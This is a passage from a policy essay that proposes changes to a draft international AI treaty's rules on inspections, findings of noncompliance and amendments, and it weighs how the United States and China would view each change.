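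The 15 seats come from MIRI's older version, which already removed the veto but still required votes in favour. The table shows what the United States would need under each rule to stop an inspection of its own site, assuming it and the requesting party both sit on the council.

| Version | Rule | What the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's older version | 8 of 15 members must vote in favour | Seven of the other 14 to withhold their support |
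| MIRI's draft of November 2025 | Both members must agree | Only its own vote |
| Suggested clause | Goes ahead unless ten members object | Ten of the 13 voting members to object |

This would be the hardest change for the leading powers to accept. Congress has already given the president a right to refuse chemical weapons inspections, and both countries' armed forces would probably demand something similar. The ban on attacking inspected sites offers them something in return. The treaty could also keep the limit of 20 inspections a year, reserve ten of each leader's 20 for requests by the other, and allow no other party more than two. If the two powers still refused, each could have the right to order ten inspections a year in the other's territory without a vote. Smaller countries would still depend on the leaders, but neither leader could block the other from inspecting its sites.

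The second change is to Article XI, on findings of noncompliance:

> All parties decide whether one of them has broken this agreement. They vote within 30 days of a report from inspectors. A finding needs more votes in favour than against, and support from at least a third of all parties. The accused party does not vote. The same procedure applies to a party accused of an unjustified attack.

Suppose the treaty had 60 parties. The United States could escape a finding if 40 of the other 59 withheld their support, or if at least as many voted against the finding as for it. That is much harder than casting one veto. Brazil would also have somewhere to take its complaint about a bombed data centre.

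The drawback is that a leading power might expect to lose votes. The UN General Assembly has already heavily outvoted the United States over a scientific panel on AI that had no power over American companies. China might feel safer, since many countries have joined its AI organisation, but it could not count on their votes. A higher threshold for severe penalties would help. A simple finding could lead to extra monitoring, while an order to surrender chips could require two thirds of the votes cast.

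The third change is to Article XIV, on amendments:

> An amendment takes effect when the United States, China and two thirds of the other parties have approved it. Until then, the existing rules remain in force.

Both leading powers keep their vetoes here, because blocking an amendment leaves the training limits unchanged. The two powers could no longer agree between themselves to exempt their own developers. The clause is also more flexible than MIRI's older version, which let any single party block an amendment.

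The leaders would lose some speed, and other states might ask for chips or money in return for their votes. But neither leader would have to accept a rule it had opposed, so this change is the least likely to keep them out of the treaty. If the leaders will accept only one of the three changes, the inspection clause is worth more. It would let other governments see the evidence themselves, and a refusal to admit inspectors would be a breach that everyone could see without a vote.
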